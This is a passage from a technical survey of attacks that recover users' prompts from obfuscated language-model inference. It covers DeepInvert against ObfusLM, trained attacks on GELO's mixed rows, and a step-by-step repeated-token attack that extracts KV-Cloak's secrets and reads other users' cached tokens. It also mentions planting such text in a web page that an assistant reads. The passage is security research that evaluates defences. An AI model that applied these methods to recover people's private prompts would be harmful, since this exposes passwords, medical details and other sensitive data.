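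The attacker could instead train on many made-up secrets, which forces the network to rely on features that do not depend on any one of them. Or the attacker could remove the secret's effect before training, for instance by sorting.

Defences that only add random noise are easier to imitate, because the attacker can draw noise from the same distribution. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes inversion models for GPT-2 Small and Mistral that are meant to recover a whole stretch of text from the hidden state of its last token. The researchers train one version on clean hidden states and three others on states with a particular defence's noise, then test every version on clean states and on states with four kinds of noise.

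### Three attacks on Centaur

Luo and colleagues used three existing attacks to test whether Centaur's shuffled values reveal the prompt. Only SIP trains an inversion model, a small recurrent network that learned from news articles unrelated to the test prompts. The other two, EIA and BRE, search for an input that reproduces the observed values. EIA searches over mixtures of vocabulary tokens, and BRE over arbitrary input vectors.

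Luo and colleagues attacked the values exposed to the Centaur cloud at softmax, GeLU and layer normalisation in the model's first layer, where they expected the most leakage. They ran each attack on the original values, the shuffled values and random numbers.

The results were scored with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the recovered text and the original. It then combines the shares of the two texts that this sequence covers into one score. If the original is "The patient has diabetes" and the attack returns "The has a diabetes", the longest shared sequence is "The has diabetes". It covers three of the four words in each text, so the score is 75%.

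| Model and attack | Original values | Shuffled values | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SIP | 84.09% | 3.86% | 3.91% |
| BERT-large, EIA | 59.24% | 2.58% | 2.13% |
| BERT-large, BRE | 38.45% | 0.43% | 0.25% |
| GPT-2 Large, SIP | 87.64% | 5.40% | 5.18% |
| GPT-2 Large, EIA | 90.99% | 6.39% | 3.85% |
| GPT-2 Large, BRE | 75.47% | 0.41% | 0.11% |

On average, the attacks did little better on shuffled values than on random numbers. The gap was larger at one of GPT-2's layer-normalisation steps, where SIP scored 12.90% on shuffled values and 2.69% on random numbers. The network may have detected something that shuffling doesn't change, or it may have produced more common words.

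These results do not prove that the shuffled values are safe, because the attacks did not account for the shuffle. Luo and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not tell that the values had been shuffled. SIP was trained on values in their original order, and EIA and BRE compared values position by position. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues found that moving about 20% of the entries was enough to make inversion much less effective. A random shuffle moves nearly all of them. It leaves an average of one entry in place regardless of the vector's length, or 0.13% of a vector with 768 entries.

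EIA and BRE could have compared sorted values, as vocabulary matching does. An attacker could also train a network on sorted rows, and would then not need to guess the secret. Luo and colleagues tested neither approach. The success of vocabulary matching suggests that sorted rows contain enough information to identify tokens, but not that a network could learn to do so. Such a network would be especially useful against BERT, where the token-by-token search does not work.

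Researchers trained one model on shuffled values, but only to estimate how disordered the values were. They used its estimates to guide a search for the original order. The recovered text scored 1.02% with a genetic algorithm and 6.87% with a gradient-based search. A better model might not have helped much, since the same search programs did badly even when given the true score of every guess.

### Hiding tokens among similar ones

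Other schemes hide which token each vector stands for. A vocabulary permutation alone gives little protection if the server can compare the relabelled embeddings with a public embedding table. SentinelLMs, a scheme from 2024, therefore also applies a transformation called glide-reflection to the embeddings. In its published code, this amounts to subtracting twice the vector's mean from every entry and then adding a random number.

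Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, broke this scheme without training a network. Suppose the random number is 0.5. Token a has the vector (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1), whose mean is 0.3, so every entry falls by 0.1 to give (0.8, −0.3, 0.3, 0.0). The nearest original vector is now c, which is 0.30 away, while a is 0.40 away. But the differences between consecutive entries are still −1.1, 0.6 and −0.3, as in a. By comparing these differences, Lin and colleagues recovered every token from versions of BERT and RoBERTa, even after ten rounds of glide-reflection and further training of the model.

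They concluded that a secure scheme should also make similar tokens hard to tell apart. A year later, *ObfusLM* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea by combining a vocabulary permutation with clustering. The user relabels the vocabulary, groups similar embeddings, and replaces each embedding with a weighted average of its group, using weights altered by random noise. For example, the new vector for "fever" might be 50% "fever", 30% "cough" and 20% "nausea". The user sends the server the altered embedding table and output layer, and after that the two exchange only relabelled token numbers.

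The scheme aims for a property called (k, ε)-anonymity. If P is the obfuscation, each embedding x must have at least k embeddings y such that, for every set O of possible results,

Pr[P(x) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[P(y) ∈ O].

A smaller ε makes the embeddings harder to tell apart. With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely for "fever" as for "cough", if "cough" is one of the k embeddings for "fever". Lin and colleagues exclude embeddings that have no close neighbours. They report that ObfusLM resists nearly 80% of attempts to recover tokens.

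The guarantee covers one embedding at a time, but a server also sees how the user's text combines them. The server may not be able to tell "fever" from "cough" by their vectors alone, yet only "fever" fits in "a ___ of 39 degrees". The user also reuses the same obfuscated embedding table across prompts, so the server can collect many examples of each token in context.

### How DeepInvert learns from the victim's data

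*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) used such examples to train a better inversion model. The earlier attack InvBert trains only on text that the attacker has obfuscated. Against ObfusLM, it learned to recognise the word "audience" when it was obfuscated with a secret the attacker had made up, but consistently misidentified it when it was obfuscated with the victim's secret. DeepInvert also trains on the victim's obfuscated vectors, although the attacker does not know which tokens they represent.

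The attacker begins with a shadow model, a copy of the victim's model obfuscated with a secret the attacker made up. Running public text through the shadow model produces labelled examples, which the attacker uses to train an inversion model to predict the tokens. For ObfusLM, Huang and colleagues used seven shadow models with different secrets so that the inversion model could not rely on the details of any one secret.

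Training then continues on the victim's unlabelled vectors. The network receives two copies of the same obfuscated sentence, with about 20% of the positions blanked out in one and 40% in the other. This step, called consistency training, pushes the network's predictions for the second copy towards those for the first. To make them match, the network has to use context to fill in the gaps. What it learns from the victim's sentences does not depend on the made-up secret.

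Early in training, the network's first choice of token is often wrong, which makes it a poor training target, but the right token is usually among its top 100. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the 500 most likely tokens instead of treating the top choice as correct.

The network being trained, the student, learns from predictions that a second copy, the teacher, makes for the lightly masked sentences. After each step, the teacher's weights become 99.8% of their old values plus 0.2% of the student's new ones, so the teacher changes slowly, averaging the student over roughly the last 500 steps. If the student learned from its own latest predictions instead, its target would change at every step and training could collapse.

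The program alternates between labelled and unlabelled examples. The share of steps that use unlabelled data rises from 30% at the start to 70% by the end, when the teacher's predictions are more reliable.

To attack defences that add noise, Huang and colleagues first rescale the vectors, because different schemes produce numbers of very different sizes. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which clean hidden states vary most. Keeping the top 384 of the 768 directions removes half of the noise if it is spread evenly, but much less of the signal. Against a noise-based scheme called DPNR with ε = 5, rescaling raised the share of recovered tokens from 25.9% to 31.6%, and removing noise raised it to 34.9%.

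### What DeepInvert recovered from ObfusLM

DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of the tokens in film reviews processed by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, while InvBert, the best earlier attack, recovered 26.2%. DeepInvert also did much better on other models and texts.

| Model and text | ε | InvBert | DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 0.1 | 28.1% | 61.9% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.1 | 26.2% | 73.5% |
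| RoBERTa, news | 0.1 | 17.5% | 78.1% |
| RoBERTa, text with labelled names | 0.1 | 27.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, medical questions | 1 | 45.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, medical questions | 1 | 57.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, company emails | 1 | 42.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, company emails | 1 | 41.9% | 78.8% |

Sensitive tokens were almost as easy to recover as the rest. On the medical questions, DeepInvert recovered 76.9% of them from Llama and 83.9% from Qwen. But its output can be fluent and still contain errors. In one medical example, it correctly recovered the description of a 32-year-old woman with a history of depression treated with fluoxetine, but changed her pulse from 132 to 110 and her nausea to diarrhoea.

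The 73.5% figure depends on letting the attacker train on the obfuscated test prompts themselves. The next table shows how recovery changed with the number of unlabelled film reviews.

| Unlabelled reviews used in training | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| 50 | 40.2% |
| 1,821 | 54.5% |
| 1,821 plus the 872 test reviews | 73.5% |

A server can store the vectors it receives and train on the prompts it is attacking, so the highest figure is realistic for those prompts. For prompts that arrive after training, 54.5% is more realistic.

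DeepInvert also used more computing power than InvBert, which had only one shadow model and half as many passes through the training data. With one shadow model and the same number of passes as InvBert, DeepInvert still recovered more than 60%. Masking made the largest difference, raising recovery from 37.7% to 70.2% when the attack used seven shadow models without comparing 500 likely tokens.

The attack works better when the attacker's public text resembles the victim's. When Huang and colleagues used 60,000 sentences from Wikipedia instead of film reviews, recovery from ObfusLM fell from 73.5% to 47.1%. Recovery with InvBert fell to 18.4%. Training the full attack on ObfusLM took seven to ten hours on one data-centre GPU for BERT or RoBERTa, and attacks on the larger models took one or two days on four GPUs.

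### Where the defences held

DeepInvert failed when a defence added enough noise, but the noise often ruined the model's answers too. The table gives results for the medical questions. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the model's answer shares with the reference answer.

| Defence | Llama: ROUGE-1 | Llama: tokens recovered | Qwen: ROUGE-1 | Qwen: tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 99.9% | 96.0% | 99.9% |
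| ObfusLM, ε = 1 | 47.1% | 80.4% | 35.3% | 85.2% |
| Santext, ε = 3 | 53.9% | 71.1% | 51.4% | 72.5% |
| DPNR, ε = 15 | 72.5% | 95.3% | 4.3% | 33.1% |
| DP-Forward, ε = 15 | 2.3% | 8.4% | 0% | 8.3% |

DP-Forward, which rescales whole matrices of hidden states before adding noise, protected nearly all the tokens but left both models useless. DPNR protected Qwen much better than Llama because Qwen's hidden states contain smaller numbers. The noise had an average size of 0.056 in both models, while the average entry was 0.366 in Llama and 0.084 in Qwen. Santext replaces some words at random, so an attacker can only guess the originals from context. DeepInvert did slightly better than InvBert against Santext.

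When RoBERTa only had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, DP-Forward and a similar scheme called CAPE could limit what DeepInvert recovered and still allow accurate answers. This result, reported by Huang and colleagues, is an exception to their conclusion that defences resist DeepInvert only by destroying the model's usefulness. A review contains many clues to its overall tone, so the model can tolerate noise that hides individual words. On a task that required labelling each name in a text, both schemes reduced the model's score to zero.

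Huang and colleagues did not test AloePri, whose designers report that it resists trained inversion, because its code was not public.

These results don't show that DeepInvert could recover prompts from the shuffled hidden states of STIP or Centaur. ObfusLM relabels tokens and blends their vectors, but it keeps the entries within each vector in their original order. DeepInvert relies on this order because it starts from a pretrained copy of the victim's model, which already works with vectors arranged that way. If the entries were shuffled, the copy would receive the numbers in the wrong positions.

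A stronger version, ObfusLM+, does shuffle the hidden dimension. It also groups and blends similar dimensions, and applies the change throughout the model. Lin and colleagues proposed it because the middle layers of ObfusLM might reveal the meaning of the text. Huang and colleagues list ObfusLM, but not ObfusLM+, among the defences they tested. Consistency training might help a network adapt to a shuffle that stays the same across many prompts, but a separate experiment would be needed to test this.

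### A trained attack on mixed rows

GELO hides hidden states by mixing whole rows together. In the design that *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* describes, trusted hardware keeps the hidden states and sends only the large matrix multiplications in attention to an ordinary graphics processor. For each batch with hidden states H, the trusted hardware draws a new random matrix A and sends U = AH. The graphics processor multiplies U by the public weights W, and the trusted hardware reverses the mixing:

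A⁻¹(AHW) = HW.

Suppose H has the rows a = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1) and b = (0.3, 0.5, −0.7, 0.2). If A turns them into 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.8a − 0.6b, the graphics processor receives:

- (0.78, 0.28, −0.32, 0.22)
- (0.54, −0.46, 0.74, −0.04)

Sorting cannot recover a or b, because the mixing has changed the values themselves, but some information remains. A is orthogonal in this example, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, so the squares of the first column add up to 0.90 both before and after mixing. GELO's designers favour orthogonal matrices because they are fast and numerically stable. To disguise the remaining information, the designers add random "shield" rows before mixing, and recommend about 5% extra rows, each 4 to 10 times as long as an ordinary row.

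They then trained a transformer with about 60 million parameters to attack the mixed rows. They removed its position information and causal mask, so reordering the input rows would only reorder the outputs. Every training example used a new mixing matrix, so the network could not learn to reverse one particular A.

In the easier test, the network had to pick out the texts in a mixture from a list of candidates. Its score is the probability it assigned to the correct texts, and guessing would give about 6%. With weak shields, which resembled real hidden states and had ordinary lengths, the network scored 82% on new mixtures. With 5% random shields at ten times the usual length, which is within the recommended range, it still scored 50%.

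One stronger setting varied the number and length of the shields, making them up to 30 times as long as usual. It reduced the score to 7% when Llama 2 supplied the descriptions of the candidate texts, but the score was 54% when a Qwen model supplied them. The low score is therefore not evidence that the shields had removed the information.

In the harder test, the network had to reconstruct the original rows. GELO's designers matched its outputs to a list that included the true rows and measured the probability assigned to the correct ones. Random guessing would give a probability of about 6.5%.

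| Texts in the mixture | Tokens from each text | Shields | Score on new mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 8–96 | 5%, five times usual length | 6.3% |
| 4 | 64 | 5%, five times usual length | 27.1% |
| 4 | 64 | 5%, five times usual length; different training settings | 41.4% |
| 4 | 64 | None | 43.8% |
| 4–8 | 32–64 | None | 22.2% |
| 8–16 | 16–32 | None | 15.4% |
| 16–32 | 8–16 | None | 11.4% |
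| 32–64 | 4–8 | None | 6.5–7.0% |

The GELO paper concludes that the attack fails under strong mixing and shielding. Mixing many texts reduced the score to about chance even without shields. The paper's explanation is that rows from the same text are related, which helps the network separate them, and short extracts from many texts provide fewer such clues.

The test supplied a list containing the right answers, so a score of 41.4% does not mean that an attacker could read 41.4% of the tokens. But changing the training settings alone raised the score from 27.1% to 41.4%, so a better-trained network might succeed where this one failed. The network did best in cases closer to a service with a few long prompts than to a busy service that mixes short prompts from many users.

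## Can chosen prompts defeat a fresh shuffle?

Drawing a new random shuffle for every block of data can still protect very little, because an attacker who can send prompts can choose one that the shuffle does not change. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attacked KV-Cloak, a scheme that protects stored attention data, using prompts that repeated a single token many times. The results let them work out the scheme's lasting secrets and then identify the tokens in other prompts, but not their order.

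### What KV-Cloak protects

Servers keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache can take many gigabytes, so operators often move it from the graphics processor to ordinary memory or shared storage, usually without encrypting it. Even a service that runs its model inside trusted hardware may keep the cache outside it.

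Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that designed Centaur, showed in *Shadow in the Cache* that anyone who can read an unprotected cache can recover the prompt. Their main attack applies vocabulary matching to the cached keys and values. When they tuned its thresholds on known text, it recovered prompts almost perfectly from the first, middle and last layers of five models.

KV-Cloak's designers considered encryption too slow. In their test, encrypting and decrypting a gigabyte of cache took about 3.0 seconds, nearly as long as the 3.4 seconds the model needed to compute it. KV-Cloak took 0.015 seconds. It also stopped their own attack, lowering the ROUGE-L score of the recovered text from 100% to 4.4% on LLaMA-7B.

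### Three reused secrets and one fresh shuffle

Servers divide the cache into blocks of b tokens, typically 16, 32 or 64. For one attention head, the values in a block form a matrix V with b rows and d columns. KV-Cloak replaces this matrix with

C = SP(VM + A).

- M rotates the numbers within each row in pairs. This changes the numbers themselves, so sorting a row no longer identifies its token.
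- A adds a marker, a secret vector of large positive numbers, to one row and leaves the other rows alone.
- P shuffles the rows.
- S mixes the shuffled rows, so that each stored row combines all of them.

KV-Cloak draws a new P for every block but reuses the same S, M and A. To read a block, the server reverses S, finds the marked row by its unusually large numbers and subtracts the marker. It never has to reverse P, because attention adds up contributions from all tokens, and their order in storage does not matter as long as keys and values move together.

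Luo, Shao and colleagues knew that S and M alone would not be enough. An attacker could send two chosen prompts and subtract one stored block from the other, leaving S(V₁ − V₂)M. With enough well-chosen differences, the attacker could solve for S and M. The fresh shuffle was supposed to prevent this, because the attacker would not know which rows to compare.

They estimated that an attacker would now need on the order of (b²d + bd²) × b! steps, and called this infeasible. For b = 16 and d = 128, the formula gives about 6 × 10^18 steps. A processor that performs 10^13 operations a second would finish in about a week, so the argument was already weak for the smallest blocks. It is much stronger for b = 32, where b! alone is about 2.6 × 10^35. The repeated-token attack avoids the factor b!.

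### Twenty-four shuffles, four results

A toy version with b = 4 and d = 2 shows how. Suppose the public model gives four tokens these values in its first layer:

- "The": (2, 1)
- "patient": (1, 3)
- "has": (−1, 2)
- "fever": (3, −1)

The secret M turns each row (x, y) into (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y), and the secret marker is (10, 20). The secret S makes each stored row by adding three of the shuffled rows, subtracting the remaining one and halving the result. It subtracts shuffled rows 4, 3, 2 and 1 to make stored rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively.

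The attacker sends "The The The The". M turns every row into (2, −1), and the marker changes one of them to (12, 19). There are 4! = 24 ways to shuffle the four rows, but three of the rows are identical, so only the position of the marked row matters. Each of its four possible positions results from six of the shuffles.

| Position of the marked row | Stored block |
|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 9), (7, 9), (7, 9), (−3, −11) |
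| 2 | (7, 9), (7, 9), (−3, −11), (7, 9) |
| 3 | (7, 9), (−3, −11), (7, 9), (7, 9) |
| 4 | (−3, −11), (7, 9), (7, 9), (7, 9) |

In the same way, a block of 16 identical tokens has about 21 trillion possible shuffles but only 16 possible results.

KV-Cloak's designers recognized that shuffling has no visible effect on repeated tokens, so they introduced the marker to make the rows differ. But the software marks only one row, which raises the number of possible results from one to b. If k rows carried different markers, there would be b!/(b − k)! possible results, or 12 in the toy example for k = 2 and all 24 for k = 3. Yi and colleagues built their attack for a single marked row and did not test whether marking more rows would resist a modified version of the attack.

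### From the results to the secrets

The attacker recovers the secrets in four steps.

1. **Collect all b results.** A long run of one token fills many blocks, and each block gets its own shuffle. Because the marked row lands in a random position each time, the attacker needs an average of 54.1 blocks to see all 16 results, or about 870 tokens. Rounding errors make copies of the same result differ slightly, so the program groups blocks that are nearly identical.
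2. **Subtract one result from another.** In the toy example, the first result minus the second is (0, 0), (0, 0), (10, 20), (−10, −20). The repeated token has cancelled out, and every remaining row is a multiple of the marker. S preserves lengths, so the size of the difference gives the marker's size, and the attacker knows that its entries are positive.
3. **Separate the token from the marker.** The attacker looks at the part of each stored row at right angles to the marker, which the marker cannot affect. This shows how S combines identical rows, and from that the attacker can calculate the transformed token, (2, −1). Removing the token from the first result leaves (5, 10) three times and (−5, −10) once, which is the marker multiplied by ½, ½, ½ and −½. Those four numbers are one column of S. Each of the other results gives another column.
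4. **Compare the token before and after M.** The attacker knows from the public weights that "The" started as (2, 1). Only one rotation turns (2, 1) into (2, −1), and that rotation is M. For longer vectors, the attacker does this for each pair of numbers.

The last step depends on M rotating fixed pairs of numbers, because one known vector would not determine a more general M. KV-Cloak needs this restriction for keys, since many models encode a token's position by rotating its key in the same way. Models do not rotate values, so the designers could have chosen a less restricted M for them. Against such an M, an attacker might get the missing information by repeating the probe with other tokens, but nobody has tested this.

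### Reading another user's block

Another user sends "The patient has fever". KV-Cloak marks the row for "The" and happens to shuffle the rows into the order "has", "fever", "The", "patient". The stored block is (5.5, 8.5), (−3.5, −9.5), (7.5, 12.5), (7.5, 7.5).

Reversing S gives (1, 2), (1, −3), (12, 19), (3, 1). The attacker does not know which row carries the marker, so the program tries each in turn, subtracting (10, 20) from that row and then reversing M. Picking the third row gives (−1, 2), (3, −1), (2, 1), (1, 3), which are the values of "has", "fever", "The" and "patient". Any other choice leaves rows that match no token. For a real block, the program tries 16 marker positions instead of 21 trillion shuffles, and looks up each row in a dictionary of the whole vocabulary.

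The attacker learns the token multiset of each block, meaning its tokens and their counts but not their order. The attacker can also see the order of the blocks.

The dictionary works because the model computes first-layer values before any attention, so the same token always has the same value vector unless the model adds position information to its starting vectors. In deeper layers the values depend on the context, and the attack does not cover them.

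The attacker must also be able to send prompts, read the resulting cache blocks and read the victim's blocks. KV-Cloak must have used the same S, M and A for both users' data. A cloud operator with access to the storage pool could meet these conditions. KV-Cloak's designers claimed security against attackers who choose prompts and see the protected result, which includes this attack. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services share secrets between users.

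### Every token in 3,000 prompts

The attack recovered 100% of the token multisets in a test on 3,000 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The prompts were between 32 and 767 tokens long. The test covered 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 13 configurations, because one model also ran with blocks of 8 and 32 tokens. (The paper's abstract gives lower counts of nine and eleven.)

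The total of 116,571,072 correct tokens counts the same text many times, once for each configuration, attention head and repeated shuffle. For the smallest model with 16-token blocks, the prompts contain about 780,000 separate tokens. The score leaves out incomplete blocks, so up to 15 tokens at the end of each prompt do not count.

Recovery was still 100% when KV-Cloak folded M into the model's weights, when it also rescaled the numbers, and when the cache came from a running copy of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

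The attack succeeded more often when the repeated prompt was longer. In tests on 100 different sets of secrets, a 512-token probe never revealed all 16 results, a 1,024-token probe did so for 60 sets, and a 2,048-token probe did so for all 100. Recovering the secrets took about one or two seconds, including running the probe through the model.

KV-Cloak's authors confirmed the vulnerability on November 17, 2026, two weeks after receiving a detailed report.

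### Putting the tokens back in order

An attacker can use a language model to guess the order of the tokens in a block, since the model assigns a higher probability to "the patient has a fever" than to "fever a has patient the". Yi and colleagues used beam search, which builds a text from left to right and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial versions. Schmaltz, Rush and Shieber (2016) had used it to order shuffled words in *Word Ordering Without Syntax*. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) describes another privacy attack that collects a set of words and then orders them with beam search.

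In this case the search kept 16 partial versions and could use each token only as often as it appeared in the block. The table shows results for 602 of the prompts. Similarity compares numerical summaries of the original and reconstructed texts, and identical texts score 1.

| How the tokens were ordered | Tokens in the right position | Prompts exactly right | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, with earlier blocks as context | 28.6% | 1 | 0.947 |
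| Language model, each block alone | 11.7% | 0 | 0.927 |
| At random within each block | 7.7% | 0 | 0.817 |

The similarity of 0.947 is further from a full reconstruction than it sounds, because the texts contain the same tokens and even random order scores 0.817. The share of correct positions, however, understates what a reader could learn, because if an intact phrase starts one place too late, all its tokens count as wrong.

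A better search would probably help. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, found that beam search tends to make mistakes late in a sentence, when the remaining words do not fit together. In one example, the sentence should have begun with "Restored in 1967", but the search put "Restored 1967," at the end.

Their own method repeatedly cuts a whole sentence into pieces and rearranges them to make it more probable. On newspaper sentences it reached a BLEU score of 50.0, compared with 47.1 for the best beam search using the same small model. Larger models raised the score to up to 54.6. But the small model assigned slightly higher probabilities, on average, to the rearranged sentences than to the originals, so even a perfect search for the most probable order would not always find the right one. The words in "The hungry cat chased the scared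 mouse", for example, can also form a sentence in which the mouse chases the cat.

Yi and colleagues also gave the tokens to two GPT models, Sol and Luna. Sol reconstructed four of the 602 prompts exactly, and Luna reconstructed none. The models had a harder task than the beam search because they received one list of tokens for the whole prompt instead of a list for each block. Sol returned all the right tokens in only 47 cases. The experiment therefore does not show how well a large model could order the tokens if it knew which block each came from.

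### Picking out a password

An attacker may not need the order. In another test, Yi and colleagues wrote 100 artificial requests, each containing a password, card number, Social Security number, medical record number, name or address. The attacker knew the rest of the request and had a list of 100 possible values. The attacker inserted each value into the request and compared the resulting tokens with those from the cache.

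The right value scored highest in 95 cases and tied with one other candidate in the remaining five, so breaking ties at random gives an expected accuracy of 97.5%. The ties occurred when two values contained the same tokens in a different order. Without the recovered tokens, accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing.

The list makes this much easier than discovering an unknown secret, such as a card number. If the model's tokenizer splits the number into single digits, the attack reveals which digits it contains but not their order. The test is closer to checking which of a hospital's known patients a request is about.

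An attacker who has not recovered the secrets can sometimes still identify the right text from a list of candidates. Rotating the rows and columns of a matrix V does not change the eigenvalues of VVᵀ, which summarise how the rows relate to one another. Yi and colleagues compared these eigenvalues to try to pick the right text for a prompt's first block from 100 candidates. They tested this on a variant of the scheme that also rescaled rows, and succeeded for 258 of 602 prompts with a Qwen model and 402 of 602 with a Llama model. The wrong candidates were random strings of tokens, so realistic alternatives might be harder to rule out.

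### What happens when the secrets change?

Once KV-Cloak replaces S, M and the marker, an attacker's old estimates are almost useless. On the set of 602 prompts, recovery fell from 100% to 0.412%, or to 1.747% when only S and the marker changed. A new probe under the new secrets brought recovery back to 100%.

Changing the secrets daily would therefore give little protection, since an attacker could send another 2,048 tokens after each change. The secrets have to change often enough that the attacker's probe and the victim's prompt never share them. Using separate secrets for each user or request would stop the attack as Yi and colleagues carried it out.

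Even that might not be enough if the attacker can put text into the victim's own prompt. For example, if an assistant read a web page containing a long run of one token, KV-Cloak would process that text with the same secrets as the rest of the request. The attacker would still need access to the cache, and nobody has tested this version of the attack.

KV-Cloak's designers had listed fast replacement of secrets as future work. Refreshing S and the marker did not make the software less accurate, but protecting and restoring the cache often changed the model's output. Yi and colleagues compared this output with the output from an untouched cache. With 32-bit numbers, about 65% of the generated segments matched closely, whether or not the secrets had changed. Nearly all the failures involved blocks that mixed real tokens with padding. With 16-bit numbers, only about 1% matched. The designers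 had reported almost no loss of accuracy, but they measured scores on question-answering tests, and those scores can stay the same when the underlying numbers shift.

GELO mixes whole rows with a new matrix for every batch, so it has no reused secret of this kind. According to *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, its trusted hardware also checks for large numbers of repeated tokens, adds random tokens to disrupt them, and computes the first few layers itself.

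GELO combines prompts from several users in one batch, so an attacker might know some of the rows that share a matrix with the victim's. Its designers simulated this by giving the attacker part of a batch. The known rows did not help the attacker recover the others until it knew more than 90% of the batch. The designers tested only standard methods for separating mixed signals, so a better way to use the known rows might exist.

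Yi and colleagues propose encrypting the cache instead, with a system called VeilKV.

### Do repeated tokens break other shuffles?

Yi and colleagues also sent repeated tokens through PermLLM and through Thomas and colleagues' implementation of the sequence permutation. They describe the results as evidence of a weakness in the whole family of shuffling schemes, but they recovered neither a prompt nor a secret from either system.

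Each test prompt had a special start token followed by copies of one ordinary token, so only the start token's row differed from the rest. For blocks of b rows, with b set to 4, 8, 16 and 32, 1,024 random shuffles with the sequence permutation produced exactly b different results. PermLLM also shuffles the entries within each row, and all 512 of its outputs were different. Sorting the entries in each row left only b different arrangements.

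These tests confirm that an attacker can tell apart fewer shuffles than the total number possible. But the b results reveal only where the start token's row went. Neither system has a reused S, M or marker for the attacker to extract, and PermLLM draws new shuffles each time, so an attacker can't use the row's position in one run to predict its position in the next. Zheng and colleagues also give PermLLM's shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt.

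If a prompt is hidden only by these two kinds of shuffle, an attacker with the model's weights does not need repeated tokens, because vocabulary matching already recovers the tokens and their order.

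## What must the attacker see and know?

To recover a prompt from shuffled hidden states, an attacker must see those states and be able to compute the hidden states each candidate token would have produced. Anyone can compute these if the model is open-weight. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the attacker needs a substitute for them, and researchers have mostly argued that substitutes exist rather than tested them.

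The table compares the main attacks by four kinds of access: the values the system exposes, the model's weights, the embedding table and tokenizer (which link tokens to vectors), and the ability to send prompts through the victim's system and see the resulting values.

| Attack | Exposed values | Weights | Embedding table and tokenizer | Own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary matching | Hidden states, shuffled or not | Up to the exposed layer | Both | Not needed |
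| Vocabulary matching by a STIP server (proposed) | Shuffled starting vectors and hidden states | Shuffled copy | Neither; the server rebuilds the table | Not needed |
| Frequency analysis | Many relabelled tokens or repeated vectors | Not needed | Neither, but similar public text | Not needed |
| Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifiers | Unshuffled hidden states | Not needed | Tokenizer | Needed |
| DeepInvert | Obfuscated vectors with entries in their original order | Original model | Both | Not needed |
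| Repeated-token attack on KV-Cloak | Stored first-layer values, the attacker's and the victim's | First layer | Both | Needed, under the same secrets |

### What open weights provide

With open weights, an attacker can compute candidate hidden states on a private machine long after saving the victim's data, so the victim's system receives no suspicious queries. To match states from layer 10, the attacker needs only the weights up to that layer.

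The attack on KV-Cloak needs even less of the model, because a token's first-layer value depends only on the embedding table, the first normalisation and one weight matrix with its bias. Yi and colleagues attacked the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by running only its first layer, because the whole model did not fit on their graphics processor.

### When the server holds only shuffled weights

In STIP and Centaur, the server's shuffled weights still form a working copy of the model. If the server feeds this copy a token's starting vector in the right shuffled order, the copy produces hidden states in the same order as the victim's, so the server does not have to sort them. According to Thomas and colleagues, the server lacks the embedding table, so it does not know which vectors to feed in. They propose two ways to overcome this.

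One works for models such as Gemma, whose output layer is the transpose of the embedding table. The server needs the output layer to run the model, so it already has every token's vector, with both the tokens and the entries shuffled. It can then rebuild the table in the right order:

1. Take one starting vector from the user's prompt and sort its entries.
2. Sort each column of the shuffled output layer and find the one with the same values.
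3. Compare the unsorted versions of the two vectors to find out how their orders differ.
4. Rearrange every column in the same way.
5. Run the resulting vectors through the shuffled model as candidates.

Suppose the starting vectors of tokens a, b and c are the same as their hidden states in the earlier toy example. The user sends a as (−0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4).

| Column in the output layer | Sorted | After rearranging | True token |
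|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0, 0.4, −0.1, 0.8) | (−0.1, 0.0, 0.4, 0.8) | (−0.1, 0.8, 0.0, 0.4) | c |
| (0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.9) | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9) | (−0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | a |
| (0.2, −0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (−0.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, −0.7) | b |

The second column contains the same values as the user's vector, and moving its last two entries to the front makes it identical to that vector. The same move puts the other columns in the user's order. In a real vector some values repeat, so one match may leave a few positions undecided, but other tokens in the prompt should settle them. In STIP the server could probably skip the first four steps, because every block returns its output in the order π, so the columns of the output layer must already be in that order.

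For models with a separate output layer, including Llama-3.1-8B, Thomas and colleagues suggest that the server save the starting vectors it receives until they cover enough of the vocabulary, and rearrange them whenever the shuffle changes. They do not estimate how long this would take. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, about 3% of the tokens in a new prompt would still be missing after a million tokens of traffic, and almost none after ten million.

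### Putting names to the vectors

Both workarounds give the server candidate vectors but not the tokens they stand for, so the server still does not know the last column of the table above. In STIP this makes the search almost pointless. Every prompt already reaches the server as a list of starting vectors in the original order, and searching the deeper layers would only return the same unlabelled list.

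A public tokenizer lists the tokens but doesn't show which vector belongs to which token, and STIP's shuffled output scores hide that too. The labels are therefore a difficulty even when the tokenizer is public, though Thomas and colleagues treat them as one only if it is secret. The server could try frequency analysis, which has recovered little in tests, but it has two better options.

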